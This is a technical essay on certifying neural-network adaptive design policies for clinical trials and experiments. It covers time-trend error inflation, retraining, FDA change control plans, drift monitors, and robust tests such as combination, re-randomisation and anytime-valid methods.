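A two-stage trial tests a drug that has no effect. Stage one has 50 patients in each arm, and 30% of them respond. The policy then assigns the drug to 80 of the next 100 patients. Meanwhile, better general care raises the response rate to 50% in both arms. The table shows the expected results.

| | Standard treatment | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
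| Stage two | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both stages | 25 of 70 (35.7%) | 55 of 130 (42.3%) |

The drug looks 6.6 percentage points better overall, although it made no difference in either stage. This happens because 62% of patients on the drug enrolled in the better period, compared with 29% of those on the standard treatment. Comparing the arms within each stage removes the false difference. Equal allocation in stage two would also have prevented it, because both arms would then have an overall rate of 40%.

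A real policy would favour the drug only after good early results. Suppose it assigns 80 of the second-stage patients to whichever arm had more responses in stage one, and the final test compares the overall response rates at the one-sided 2.5% level. By the normal approximation, the false-positive rate is about 2.5% if the response rate in both arms stays at 30% or 50%. If the response rate starts at 30% and rises between the stages, the false-positive rate is about 4% for a rise of 5 points, 6% for 10 points and 13% for 20 points. If the response rate falls from 50% to 30%, the false-positive rate is below 1%.

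A sponsor who simulated this trial at constant response rates between 30% and 50% would not find the problem, however many simulations they ran. When the population is stable, it doesn't matter when a patient enrolled. Both rates in the example would lie in the certified region, yet the trial's error probability would be about five times the certified probability. The certified region therefore has to limit how much the rate may change during the trial, as well as how high or low it may be.

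### How large the inflation can be

Robertson and colleagues review a 2018 study by Villar and colleagues that measured this effect in simulated two-arm trials. Each trial enrolled 100 patients in groups of ten, and the control response rate rose steadily by up to 24 percentage points from the first group to the last. The intended error rate was 5%.

| Allocation rule | Error rate with no trend | Error rate with a 24-point rise |
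|---|---|---|
| Optimal allocation, which preserves power while reducing treatment failures | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
| A variant of Thompson sampling, which favours the arm more likely to be best | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| FLGI, which plans ahead to benefit as many patients as possible | 5% | Almost 25% |

The trend doesn't cause the Thompson variant's 9% error rate, and a stricter threshold could correct it. FLGI is more worrying for certification, because it meets the target exactly in a stable population but has the highest error rate of the three when the population changes. Rules that benefit patients most tend to divide them most unequally between the arms, which also makes these rules the most sensitive to trends. A network trained to treat as many trial patients as possible successfully may behave like FLGI.

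Villar and colleagues conclude that a trend seriously inflates the error rate of such rules only if it changes the outcome probability by more than 25%. Many short trials will end without a change that large. But Robertson and colleagues cite the view that trends are likely in infectious diseases and in platform trials, which may add treatments for many years. Sponsors also want to adapt these trials. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* includes a request that the guideline explicitly recognise platform designs.

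ICH warns in the E20 draft that response-adaptive randomization is susceptible to bias and a higher Type I error probability when there are time trends. It expects a sponsor proposing such a design to address this risk, given the trial's length and how likely background care is to change. The sponsor can choose a final test that withstands trends, which usually reduces power, or restrict the policy itself. In the two-stage example, suppose a rule outside the network guarantees the standard treatment at least 40% of patients in each stage. The expected overall rates are then 38.9% and 40.9%, so the false difference falls from 6.6 points to 2.0. Robertson and colleagues also report that rules protecting the control arm's share are particularly robust. The restriction works even for an opaque policy, because it applies to the network's output.

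### What trend scenarios can cover

The sponsor can also simulate trends directly. A steady rise or fall adds one nuisance parameter, its size, so the seven sizes that Villar and colleagues used would make the grid seven times as large. Real trends can take many other shapes, such as a sudden jump or a seasonal cycle. If each of ten groups of patients could have any of six response rates, the rate could have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible histories, before the sponsor varied anything else.

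Nobody can simulate all of these with 100,000 runs each, so the sponsor has to choose, and knowledge of the disease helps. Robertson and colleagues mention a study that used an epidemic model to generate infections for a possible COVID-19 vaccine trial, which is more convincing than assuming an arbitrary straight-line trend. They also note that researchers have done little work on estimating real trends, so a sponsor may struggle to justify the largest change in the grid. Even a well-chosen set of trends supports premise 5 only for the kinds of change the sponsor simulated.

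Some changes also alter which conclusion is correct. For example, a new virus variant might make a vaccine ineffective halfway through a trial. Before anyone can count false claims in this scenario, the sponsor has to decide whether the trial is meant to measure the vaccine's average effect or its effect at the end.

Adding trends to the training won't help a DAD network that ignores the order of its data unless the network also receives the time of each outcome as an input or is given an architecture that uses the order.

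### Four ways a learned policy can change

Whether premise 1 holds depends on how the certificate defines the policy. The certificate can specify the exact weights of a frozen network, but it has to specify a procedure if the network learns after approval.

| Policy | What to certify | What to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | The weights and the software that runs them | The network in every scenario |
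| Retrained during the experiment | The initial weights and the whole retraining procedure | The retraining inside every run |
| Retrained between experiments | Each new set of weights, or a procedure with an acceptance test | Each new network before use |
| Hosted model that its supplier may alter | A fixed version, if the supplier guarantees one | That version, with regular checks for changes |

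**Frozen networks.** The developer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because the network's inputs also have to arrive as they did in the simulations. Robertson and colleagues note that missing or misclassified outcomes can bias the allocation probabilities. For some conventional rules, delayed responses hardly affected power as long as more than 60% of responses were available by the end of recruitment, but a sponsor can't assume the same for a network. Robertson and colleagues knew of no UK randomization company offering response-adaptive designs, so trials had to pause randomization for every change in the ratio. If the policy was simulated with an update after every patient, a hospital that updates it once a month to avoid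 these pauses is running a different policy from the one simulated.

A frozen network that always assigns the same arm after the same history can also bias a drug trial, because staff may predict the next assignment. ICH discourages deterministic allocation for this reason. The network can instead return probabilities, and the trial's randomization system can use them to draw each treatment.

Step-DAD retrains its policy on data from the real experiment, so the final weights don't exist when the certificate is issued. The policy is still well defined if the whole retraining procedure is fixed in advance, including when retraining happens, how the posterior is fitted and how many training updates are run. The certificate should limit updates by number rather than by time, because a slower computer would complete fewer in the same time. These settings affect performance. For example, the policy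 gained less information when Hedman and colleagues cut the number of samples used to fit the posterior from the usual 20,000 to 4,000.

Every simulated run then has to include its own retraining. Retraining the network once and testing the result in 100,000 runs isn't enough, because that network is adapted to one history. The same chance results that distort the final analysis may also have distorted the retraining, and only runs that include both will show the combined effect.

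Retraining the policy in every simulated run takes a lot of computing. In Hedman and colleagues' test with one hidden source, each retraining took 2,500 updates, so a single scenario with 100,000 runs would need 250 million, or 5,000 times as many as the original training. At a minute of retraining per run, six scenarios would take about 14 months on one machine, and a grid of 1,296 scenarios would take almost 250 years. A thousand machines could finish the larger grid in 90 days. The 16 histories behind the published Step-DAD estimates are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even if none of them ended in a false claim, the true rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

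Freezing the network avoids this problem, but then Step-DAD can't recover when the prior is wrong. But retraining doesn't solve drift in general, because Step-DAD's posterior treats the unknown θ as constant. If θ changes halfway through the experiment, retraining will fit the policy to a mixture of old and new conditions.

A laboratory might retrain its network every few months and freeze it for each experiment. Simulating each new version is feasible because a frozen network runs quickly, but testing more versions raises the chance that a bad one will pass. With 10,000 runs, a policy whose true error probability is 2.6% has about a 26% chance of passing a 2.5% limit. If ten successive versions all had that error probability, the chance that at least one would pass is about 95%. More runs or a stricter limit would reduce this risk.

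A sponsor that uses a hosted language model may be unable to inspect its weights or stop the supplier from changing them. To check for changes, the sponsor can send the model a fixed set of test histories every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes the decision for 1% of histories like those in the test, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, provided the model's answers aren't random. Changes that affect fewer histories could go unnoticed. For a high-stakes experiment, the sponsor should insist on a version that the supplier can't alter, or run its own copy.

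### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve a procedure for changing a medical device before the changes are made. Under a 2022 US law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers AI-enabled devices and is not binding. The agency issued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

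The plan has three parts, which the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance explains. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), the description should also state how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they are global or local. Local updates would complicate a certificate for a design policy, because each hospital could have a different network.

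Ballard Spahr explains that a change requires a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria. Departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device. But the FDA doesn't count skipping a planned change as a deviation, so the manufacturer can keep the old version.

A plan for a dose-finding network might allow the developer to retrain it twice a year on a prior updated with completed trials, while keeping the same architecture, inputs and doses. The protocol would require 100,000 runs in each scenario, including some scenarios the developer had never used in training, and would set limits on errors and toxicities. The plan would not cover adding a higher dose.

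When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a change control plan, the law also requires the comparison to use the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Each new version of a design policy similarly needs to be compared with the original. If each version were compared only with the one before, and could choose the right dose one percentage point less often, ten updates could lower that rate by ten points without any of them failing the test.

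The analogy is limited by the available test data. The FDA expects a device's test data to be independent of its training data and generally to come from several sites. A developer can test a diagnostic network this way on thousands of stored scans, but stored records don't show how patients would have responded to the different treatments a new design policy might choose. The policy's acceptance test will therefore rely mostly on a simulator. A change control plan can keep premises 1 to 3 true as the network changes, but someone still has to check whether the simulator matches the patients.

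### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate needs to state when it stops applying. It should record the policy's fingerprint, the versions of the simulator and analysis software, and the certified region, including the largest trend it covers. If the fingerprint changes outside an approved plan, the certificate should lapse immediately. Changes in the world are harder to detect, because the sponsor sees only noisy estimates of the nuisance parameters. The FDA's placebo-mortality example waits until the end of the trial to compare such an estimate with the simulated range, but a monitor can make the comparison earlier, while there is still time to act.

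Suppose the two-stage trial's certificate covers control response rates from 20% to 40%, but the true rate is 50% by the end of stage two. The expected overall rate among control patients is still within the certified range, at 35.7%, because it includes the 50 patients from stage one. The monitor should therefore check recent patients separately.

Even then, the monitor will usually miss the change, because stage two has only 20 control patients. Suppose it raises an alarm if at least 13 of them respond, which would happen about 2% of the time if the true rate were 40%, the edge of the region. If the true rate is 50%, the chance of an alarm is only 13%. Equal allocation would give 50 control patients, and a similar alarm, set at 27 responses, would have a 34% chance of detecting the same change. The policy has made drift harder to detect by assigning so few patients to the control arm. Data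 from patients on the drug can't make up for this, because a higher response rate among them might mean that the drug works.

Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks has a 64% chance of at least one. Reducing that overall chance to 5% requires limiting the chance at each check to about 0.26%. With 20 control patients, the alarm would then go off at 15 or more responses, and it would detect a true response rate of 50% only 2% of the time.

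A cumulative sum chart detects lasting changes better because it accumulates evidence across patients. To detect a rise from 30% to 50%, the statistician adds 0.51 to a running total for each control patient who responds and subtracts 0.34 for each who doesn't, resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below. The two numbers are the logarithms of 50/30 and 70/50, which measure how strongly each outcome favours one rate over the other. Setting the alarm at 6.9 gives, on average, no more than one false alarm per 1,000 control patients. After the rate jumps to 50%, the chart takes about 75 control patients to detect the change. If only one patient in five receives the control, the delay is about 375 patients in total, almost twice the size of the whole trial. Lowering the threshold to 4.6 cuts the delay to just under 50 control patients but allows a false alarm as often as once per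 100.

The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm stops the trial, frequent false alarms would be unacceptable. They are easier to tolerate if the trial instead switches to a simpler design that the sponsor has already certified for a wider region. In a drug trial, the simpler design could be equal allocation, and a false alarm would mean more patients receive the worse treatment. In DAD's temporal-discounting experiment, it could be the fixed set of questions, which yielded about half as much information as the questions the network chose. If a missed change could lead to a false claim about a drug, the sponsor should accept more false alarms.

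Switching to a fallback doesn't correct the data already collected. If the alarm in the two-stage trial comes after 50 second-stage patients have been assigned, and the other 50 are split equally, the false difference is still 3.1 points. The final analysis has to allow for this, for example by comparing patients within the same period.

The switch also has to be part of the simulated policy, because otherwise premise 1 becomes false as soon as an alarm sounds. Alarms and the trial's result both depend on how well control patients do, so switching can change the error rate even when every alarm is false. The simulations should run the network, the monitor and the fallback together, with and without drift.

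In a confirmatory drug trial, the sponsor shouldn't operate the monitor. Response rates in a single arm reveal interim results, and ICH strongly recommends that only the independent committee and its statisticians see them. They could watch the control arm and tell the sponsor only that the trial should switch to its fallback.

After a real alarm, the sponsor can simulate the policy under the new conditions and restore the certificate if the policy passes. A certificate should also expire after a set period or number of experiments, even without an alarm, because a monitor can miss changes in quantities it doesn't track. For example, if a hospital started treating each arm on its own ward, the average response rate might stay the same, and a monitor that tracks only that rate would miss the change.

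## Guarantees that hold whatever policy runs

The rising response rate in the two-stage trial pushed its false-positive rate to 13% because the final test pooled patients from both stages. If the statistician instead tests each stage separately and combines the two results with weights chosen beforehand, the false-positive rate stays at about 2.5%, however the policy divides the second-stage patients and however much care improves between the stages. Establishing this doesn't require simulating the policy. Other methods also give guarantees that don't depend on the policy, but all require assumptions, and most lose some statistical power.

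### Combination tests

Let z₁ be the test statistic from the first-stage patients and z₂ the statistic from the second-stage patients alone. The policy can use the first-stage data to choose how many patients enter stage two, which patients they are and how to divide them between the arms. If the drug has no effect, z₂ follows a standard normal distribution whatever the policy chooses, so z₂ is independent of z₁. *Adaptive enrichment trials* uses this argument for trials that may restrict enrolment to a subgroup halfway through. The combined statistic is

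z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

The combined z is also standard normal, so it exceeds 1.96 only 2.5% of the time. With equal weights, z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 1.8 give z = 3.0/√2 = 2.12, and the trial succeeds although neither stage would have succeeded alone. The error rate stays the same even if a committee overrides the network between the stages or a supplier replaces it, so this claim no longer depends on premise 1.

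The statistician has to fix the weights before seeing any data. Someone who chose the most favourable weights afterwards would make a false claim 6.2% of the time.

ICH prefers methods that allow departures from the planned rule. For trials that change their sample size, it recommends tests with pre-specified weights. With a conventional test, changing the sample size in response to the interim effect can more than double the Type I error probability. For response-adaptive randomization, ICH describes changing the randomization ratio at only one or a few interim analyses and combining the stages with fixed weights. Power and expected sample size still depend on the planned rule.

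Real trials have used this method. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting adaptive trials, describes a two-stage trial of crofelemer that selected one dose after the first stage. The trial's statisticians combined the p-values from the two stages at the one-sided 2.5% level.

Selecting a dose requires another correction, because the better of two useless doses will often look good by chance. In a closed test, the sponsor can claim that the high dose works only after rejecting both the hypothesis that the high dose has no effect and the hypothesis that neither dose has an effect. Suppose z₁ is 1.2 for the high dose and lower for the low dose, and only the high dose continues, with z₂ = 1.8. For the second hypothesis, a Bonferroni correction doubles the first-stage p-value from 11.5% to 23%, which corresponds to z₁ = 0.74. The combined statistic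 falls from 2.12 to 1.80, so the sponsor cannot claim that the high dose works. *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs* explains that this approach lets investigators drop hypotheses, change sample sizes and alter allocation ratios after seeing the interim data.

Fixed weights can waste information when the stages turn out very different in size. If the weights are equal but stage two enrols four times as many patients as stage one, the combined test is as powerful as a pooled test with 10% fewer patients. If stage two enrols nine times as many, it is as powerful as a pooled test with 20% fewer.

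In the two-stage trial, the fixed weights reduce power very little. If the drug works in 50% of patients and the standard treatment in 30%, the normal approximation gives a power of about 77% for the combination test and 84% for a trial that divides all 200 patients equally. Almost all of the difference comes from the 80–20 split in stage two. Ideal weights would raise the combination test's power by less than one percentage point.

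The guarantee also depends on how the statistician computes each stage's result. According to *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection*, if there is no effect, small p-values in a later stage must be no more likely than chance allows, whatever the earlier p-values were. In practice this often holds only approximately, for large samples. Survival trials can violate the condition. For example, a policy might enlarge stage two because the tumours of first-stage patients are shrinking. If those patients' later survival counts towards z₂, then z₂ is no longer independent of the information behind the decision. The statistician can avoid this by counting each patient's outcome towards the stage in which they enrolled.

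A learned policy may also make a new decision after every patient, leaving no stages large enough to test separately. Robertson and Wason (2019), in *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials*, developed tests for this situation that guarantee control of the familywise error rate for normally distributed outcomes and many allocation rules. *Familywise error rate control for block response-adaptive randomization* describes their method as reweighting the usual z-statistic repeatedly during the trial. Robertson and Wason also show that the ordinary z-test can produce too many false positives in such trials, even after a Bonferroni correction.

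None of these tests corrects the estimated size of the effect. A trial that continues with the best-looking dose still tends to overstate that dose's benefit, and ICH expects the sponsor to evaluate that bias separately, by calculation or simulation.

### Replaying the allocation

A re-randomisation test can protect against trends even if the policy changes the allocation after every patient. *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error* (Simon and Simon, 2011) describes a version in which the statistician keeps the real outcomes in their original order and reruns the allocation rule from the first patient with new random numbers. Each rerun produces different assignments and therefore a different gap between the arms. If the drug affects nobody, every patient would have had the same outcome on either treatment, so the real assignments are one more draw from the same process. If 199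 of 9,999 reruns favour the drug at least as strongly as the real trial did, the p-value is 200/10,000, or 2%.

The replays run the policy but need no simulated patients. Rosenberger points out in *Randomization Tests* that the replays have to use the policy's actual assignment probabilities. Shuffling the treatment labels as if every order were equally likely would not be valid.

Every replay contains the same trend as the real trial. Suppose the two-stage trial ends with a difference of 6.6 percentage points in the drug's favour, the amount expected from improving care alone. A conventional test that pools the stages gives a p-value of 18%. In the replays, whichever arm does better by chance in stage one also receives most of the patients in the better period, so large differences are common. If a coin flip decides ties, about 41% of replays favour the drug by at least 6.6 points, so the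 real result is unremarkable.

This protection requires the trend to be independent of the assignments. Simon and Simon note that it can fail if knowledge of the current randomization weights affects the prognosis of future patients. For example, doctors who know that the network currently favours the drug might enrol healthier patients, who would not have entered the trial in a replay with different weights. The weights must therefore stay confidential.

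A deterministic DAD network has nothing to re-randomise. Its first design is always the same, and because the first outcome is held fixed, the second design is the same too. Every replay therefore reproduces the real experiment exactly, so the p-value is always 100% and the test never rejects the null hypothesis, whether or not it is true. Robertson and colleagues exclude such rules from their definition of response-adaptive randomization, which requires every treatment to have a probability above zero.

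If the network adds only a little randomness, the p-value can still be unable to reach 2.5%. Suppose the network gives each of 20 patients its preferred treatment with 99% probability, and all 20 happen to receive it. About 82% of replays will reproduce the real trial, so the p-value can't be lower than that. Even at 90%, the p-value would be at least 12%. The preferred treatment's probability would have to be below about 83% for such a trial to reach 2.5%.

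Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, offer another solution for deterministic rules. The statistician shuffles the outcomes and reruns the policy on the shuffled list, which can change its assignments. If seven of ten patients responded, there are 120 possible orders. Shuffling is valid only if outcomes don't change over time, so a sponsor who uses it to get power from a deterministic network gives up the protection against trends.

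Their method also helps when a policy is too slow to replay thousands of times. The statistician draws alternative assignments with a faster procedure and weights each one based on how likely the real policy was to produce it. If the faster procedure draws two sets of assignments equally often, but the policy would have produced one of them twice as often, that set gets twice the weight. Nair and Janson use similar weights to test for drift. They reorder the complete records and weight each order by the probability that the policy would have made those choices.

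Simon and Simon report that response-adaptive randomization can cause a "substantial reduction in statistical power" when the error rate is preserved in this way, and ICH warns that such a design may be less powerful than one with fixed randomization.

### Evidence that remains valid at any time

Some policies also decide when to stop an experiment, for example by continuing until the evidence looks strong enough. Anytime-valid methods control the error rate no matter how often someone checks the results.

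These methods can be understood as a series of fair bets against the hypothesis of no effect. Suppose a network chooses one of ten doses for each pair of patients, and a coin flip decides which patient gets the drug and which gets the standard treatment. Only pairs in which exactly one patient responds are informative. If no dose has an effect, the responder is equally likely to be on either treatment, whatever dose the network chose. The statistician starts with a score of 1 and, after each informative pair, multiplies it by 1.4 if the responder was on the drug and by 0.6 if not. The two multipliers average 1, so the expected score stays at 1 if no dose has an effect.

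The score can therefore reach 40 at most one time in 40. If it did so more often, a statistician who stopped as soon as it reached 40 would have an average score above 1, which is impossible with fair bets. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so a threshold of 40 limits the error rate to 2.5%. Fourteen pairs in favour of the drug and two against would reach that threshold, with a score of 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6², or just over 40. The 2.5% limit holds whatever dose the network chooses at any time, even if the statistician checks the score after every pair.

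This freedom reduces power. Suppose the drug wins 70% of informative pairs. A test run only once, after 50 such pairs, detects the effect 78% of the time. The running score reaches 40 by then in only about two thirds of experiments, but it does so within 32 pairs in about 41% of them, so many experiments could stop early.

Cho and colleagues say anytime-valid methods are often underpowered because they stay valid under every possible policy, not only the one that ran. Exact versions of these methods also require known limits on how widely the outcomes can vary. The simulation-based intervals that Cho and colleagues propose are valid for fewer policies, but were up to 50% narrower than existing ones. Halving an interval's width by collecting more data normally takes four times as many observations.

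### Why the policy cancels in Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis can ignore the policy altogether if the policy uses only recorded data. The probability of a history is a product of the policy's choices and the outcomes, a split that Nair and Janson also use in their tests. By Bayes' theorem,

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × Π π(ξₜ | hₜ₋₁) × Π p(yₜ | θ, ξₜ)

Here π(ξₜ | hₜ₋₁) is the probability that the policy chooses design ξₜ after the history so far. It doesn't depend on θ, so it multiplies the posterior by the same factor for every value of θ, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 cancels it.

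Suppose seven of ten patients respond to a drug, and every response rate was equally plausible beforehand. The 95% posterior interval runs from about 39% to 89%. The interval is the same whether the investigators planned on ten patients from the start, planned to stop at the seventh response, or let a network decide when to stop.

The cancellation fails if the policy uses information that the data don't include. Suppose doctors choose the dose partly by how ill a patient looks, and nobody records that. The choice of dose then carries information about the patient's likely outcome, and an analysis that ignores this will be wrong. For the same reason, the experimenters should record every input the network receives.

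The result also relies entirely on the model, so it doesn't protect against a ward effect that the model omits. Cancellation doesn't control the Type I error probability either. A network that checks the posterior after every patient and stops as soon as the drug looks better will produce more false positives than one that checks once, even though every posterior is correct given the model and prior. The statistician can guarantee that, averaged over the prior, a 95% posterior interval contains the truth 95% of the time under any policy.

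This applies to the exact posterior. If a neural network approximates the posterior, its accuracy may depend on which histories it was trained on, and therefore on the policy.

### Limits enforced outside the network

These methods protect the conclusions but not the patients or equipment. For some harms, the developer can limit the network's choices before they reach the experiment. If the maximum dose is 8 mg, a short program can replace any higher dose with 8 mg before it reaches the pump. The developer then only has to check the program and the pump, not the network. Sample size can have limits too, and ICH asks sponsors to specify and justify a minimum and a maximum in advance.

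A limit can also depend on outcomes. Suppose patients enter a dose-finding trial in groups of three, and the trial stops once three patients in total have had severe toxicities. At most five patients can have a severe toxicity, because the worst case is two before the last group and three within it. This holds for any policy and any drug, provided that staff see each group's results before treating the next and no toxicities appear later.

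But a limit restricts only the quantity it is set on, so a dose cap does not limit the number of severe reactions. If 5% of patients have a severe reaction at 8 mg, and the network gives 60 patients that dose, there is a 95% chance that at least one will have a severe reaction, although no dose exceeds the cap. A cap that is too low may also stop the trial from finding the best dose.

### What is left for simulation

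In a randomised trial, the final analysis can protect against false claims, and hard limits can protect against harms specified in advance. Simulation is still needed to check whether the policy is efficient and how often it causes harms that no limit covers, such as giving many patients the worse treatment.

This division greatly reduces the computing needed. With 1,000 runs per scenario instead of 100,000, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is usually good enough for planning. At a minute of retraining per run, Step-DAD would need about four days for six scenarios on one machine, instead of 14 months. Mistakes in the simulator would also do less damage, because a sponsor who overestimates the power may waste a trial but won't have raised the chance of approving a useless drug.

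The assumptions behind the analysis can still fail. If each arm has its own ward, neither a combination test nor a re-randomisation test can separate the ward's effect from the drug's, so the sponsor has to run the trial in a way that avoids this confounding.

### Experiments without randomisation or a null hypothesis

A more basic objection is that many scientific experiments have neither randomisation nor a null hypothesis. DAD's search for a hidden source, for example, has no randomisation to replay and no useful hypothesis of "no effect" to reject.

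The objection is right about re-randomisation tests, but anytime-valid methods can still help if the simulator has an explicit likelihood. The statistician averages the probability of the observed history over the prior, then divides that average by the history's probability under each possible truth θ. The policy cancels from this ratio. If θ is the truth, the ratio averages 1 and reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The set of every θ with a ratio below 20 therefore contains the truth at least 95% of the time, for every possible truth and any policy. With seven responses among ten patients and the same prior as before, the set runs from about 27% to 96%. A standard exact interval for a trial fixed at ten patients is narrower, from 35% to 93%.

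That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the likelihood, which in many laboratories is the least certain part of the simulator. Nair and Janson's prediction intervals require no likelihood and cover the next outcome with a stated probability under any known policy. However, they require outcomes to behave the same way throughout the experiment. If the policy is a deterministic network, so few reorderings of the data may have nonzero weight that the intervals become too wide to be useful.

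A laboratory can often create the missing randomisation by ending with a small conventional experiment. If a network has searched hundreds of alloys for the strongest, the researchers can make ten new samples of the alloy it chose and ten of the standard alloy, test all 20 in random order, and base their claim only on those results. The network's search then can't inflate the error rate, however it worked. This method requires 20 extra samples and a result that someone can reproduce, so it would not work for a search that uses up its only sample, or for a source that stops emitting before anyone can return to it.
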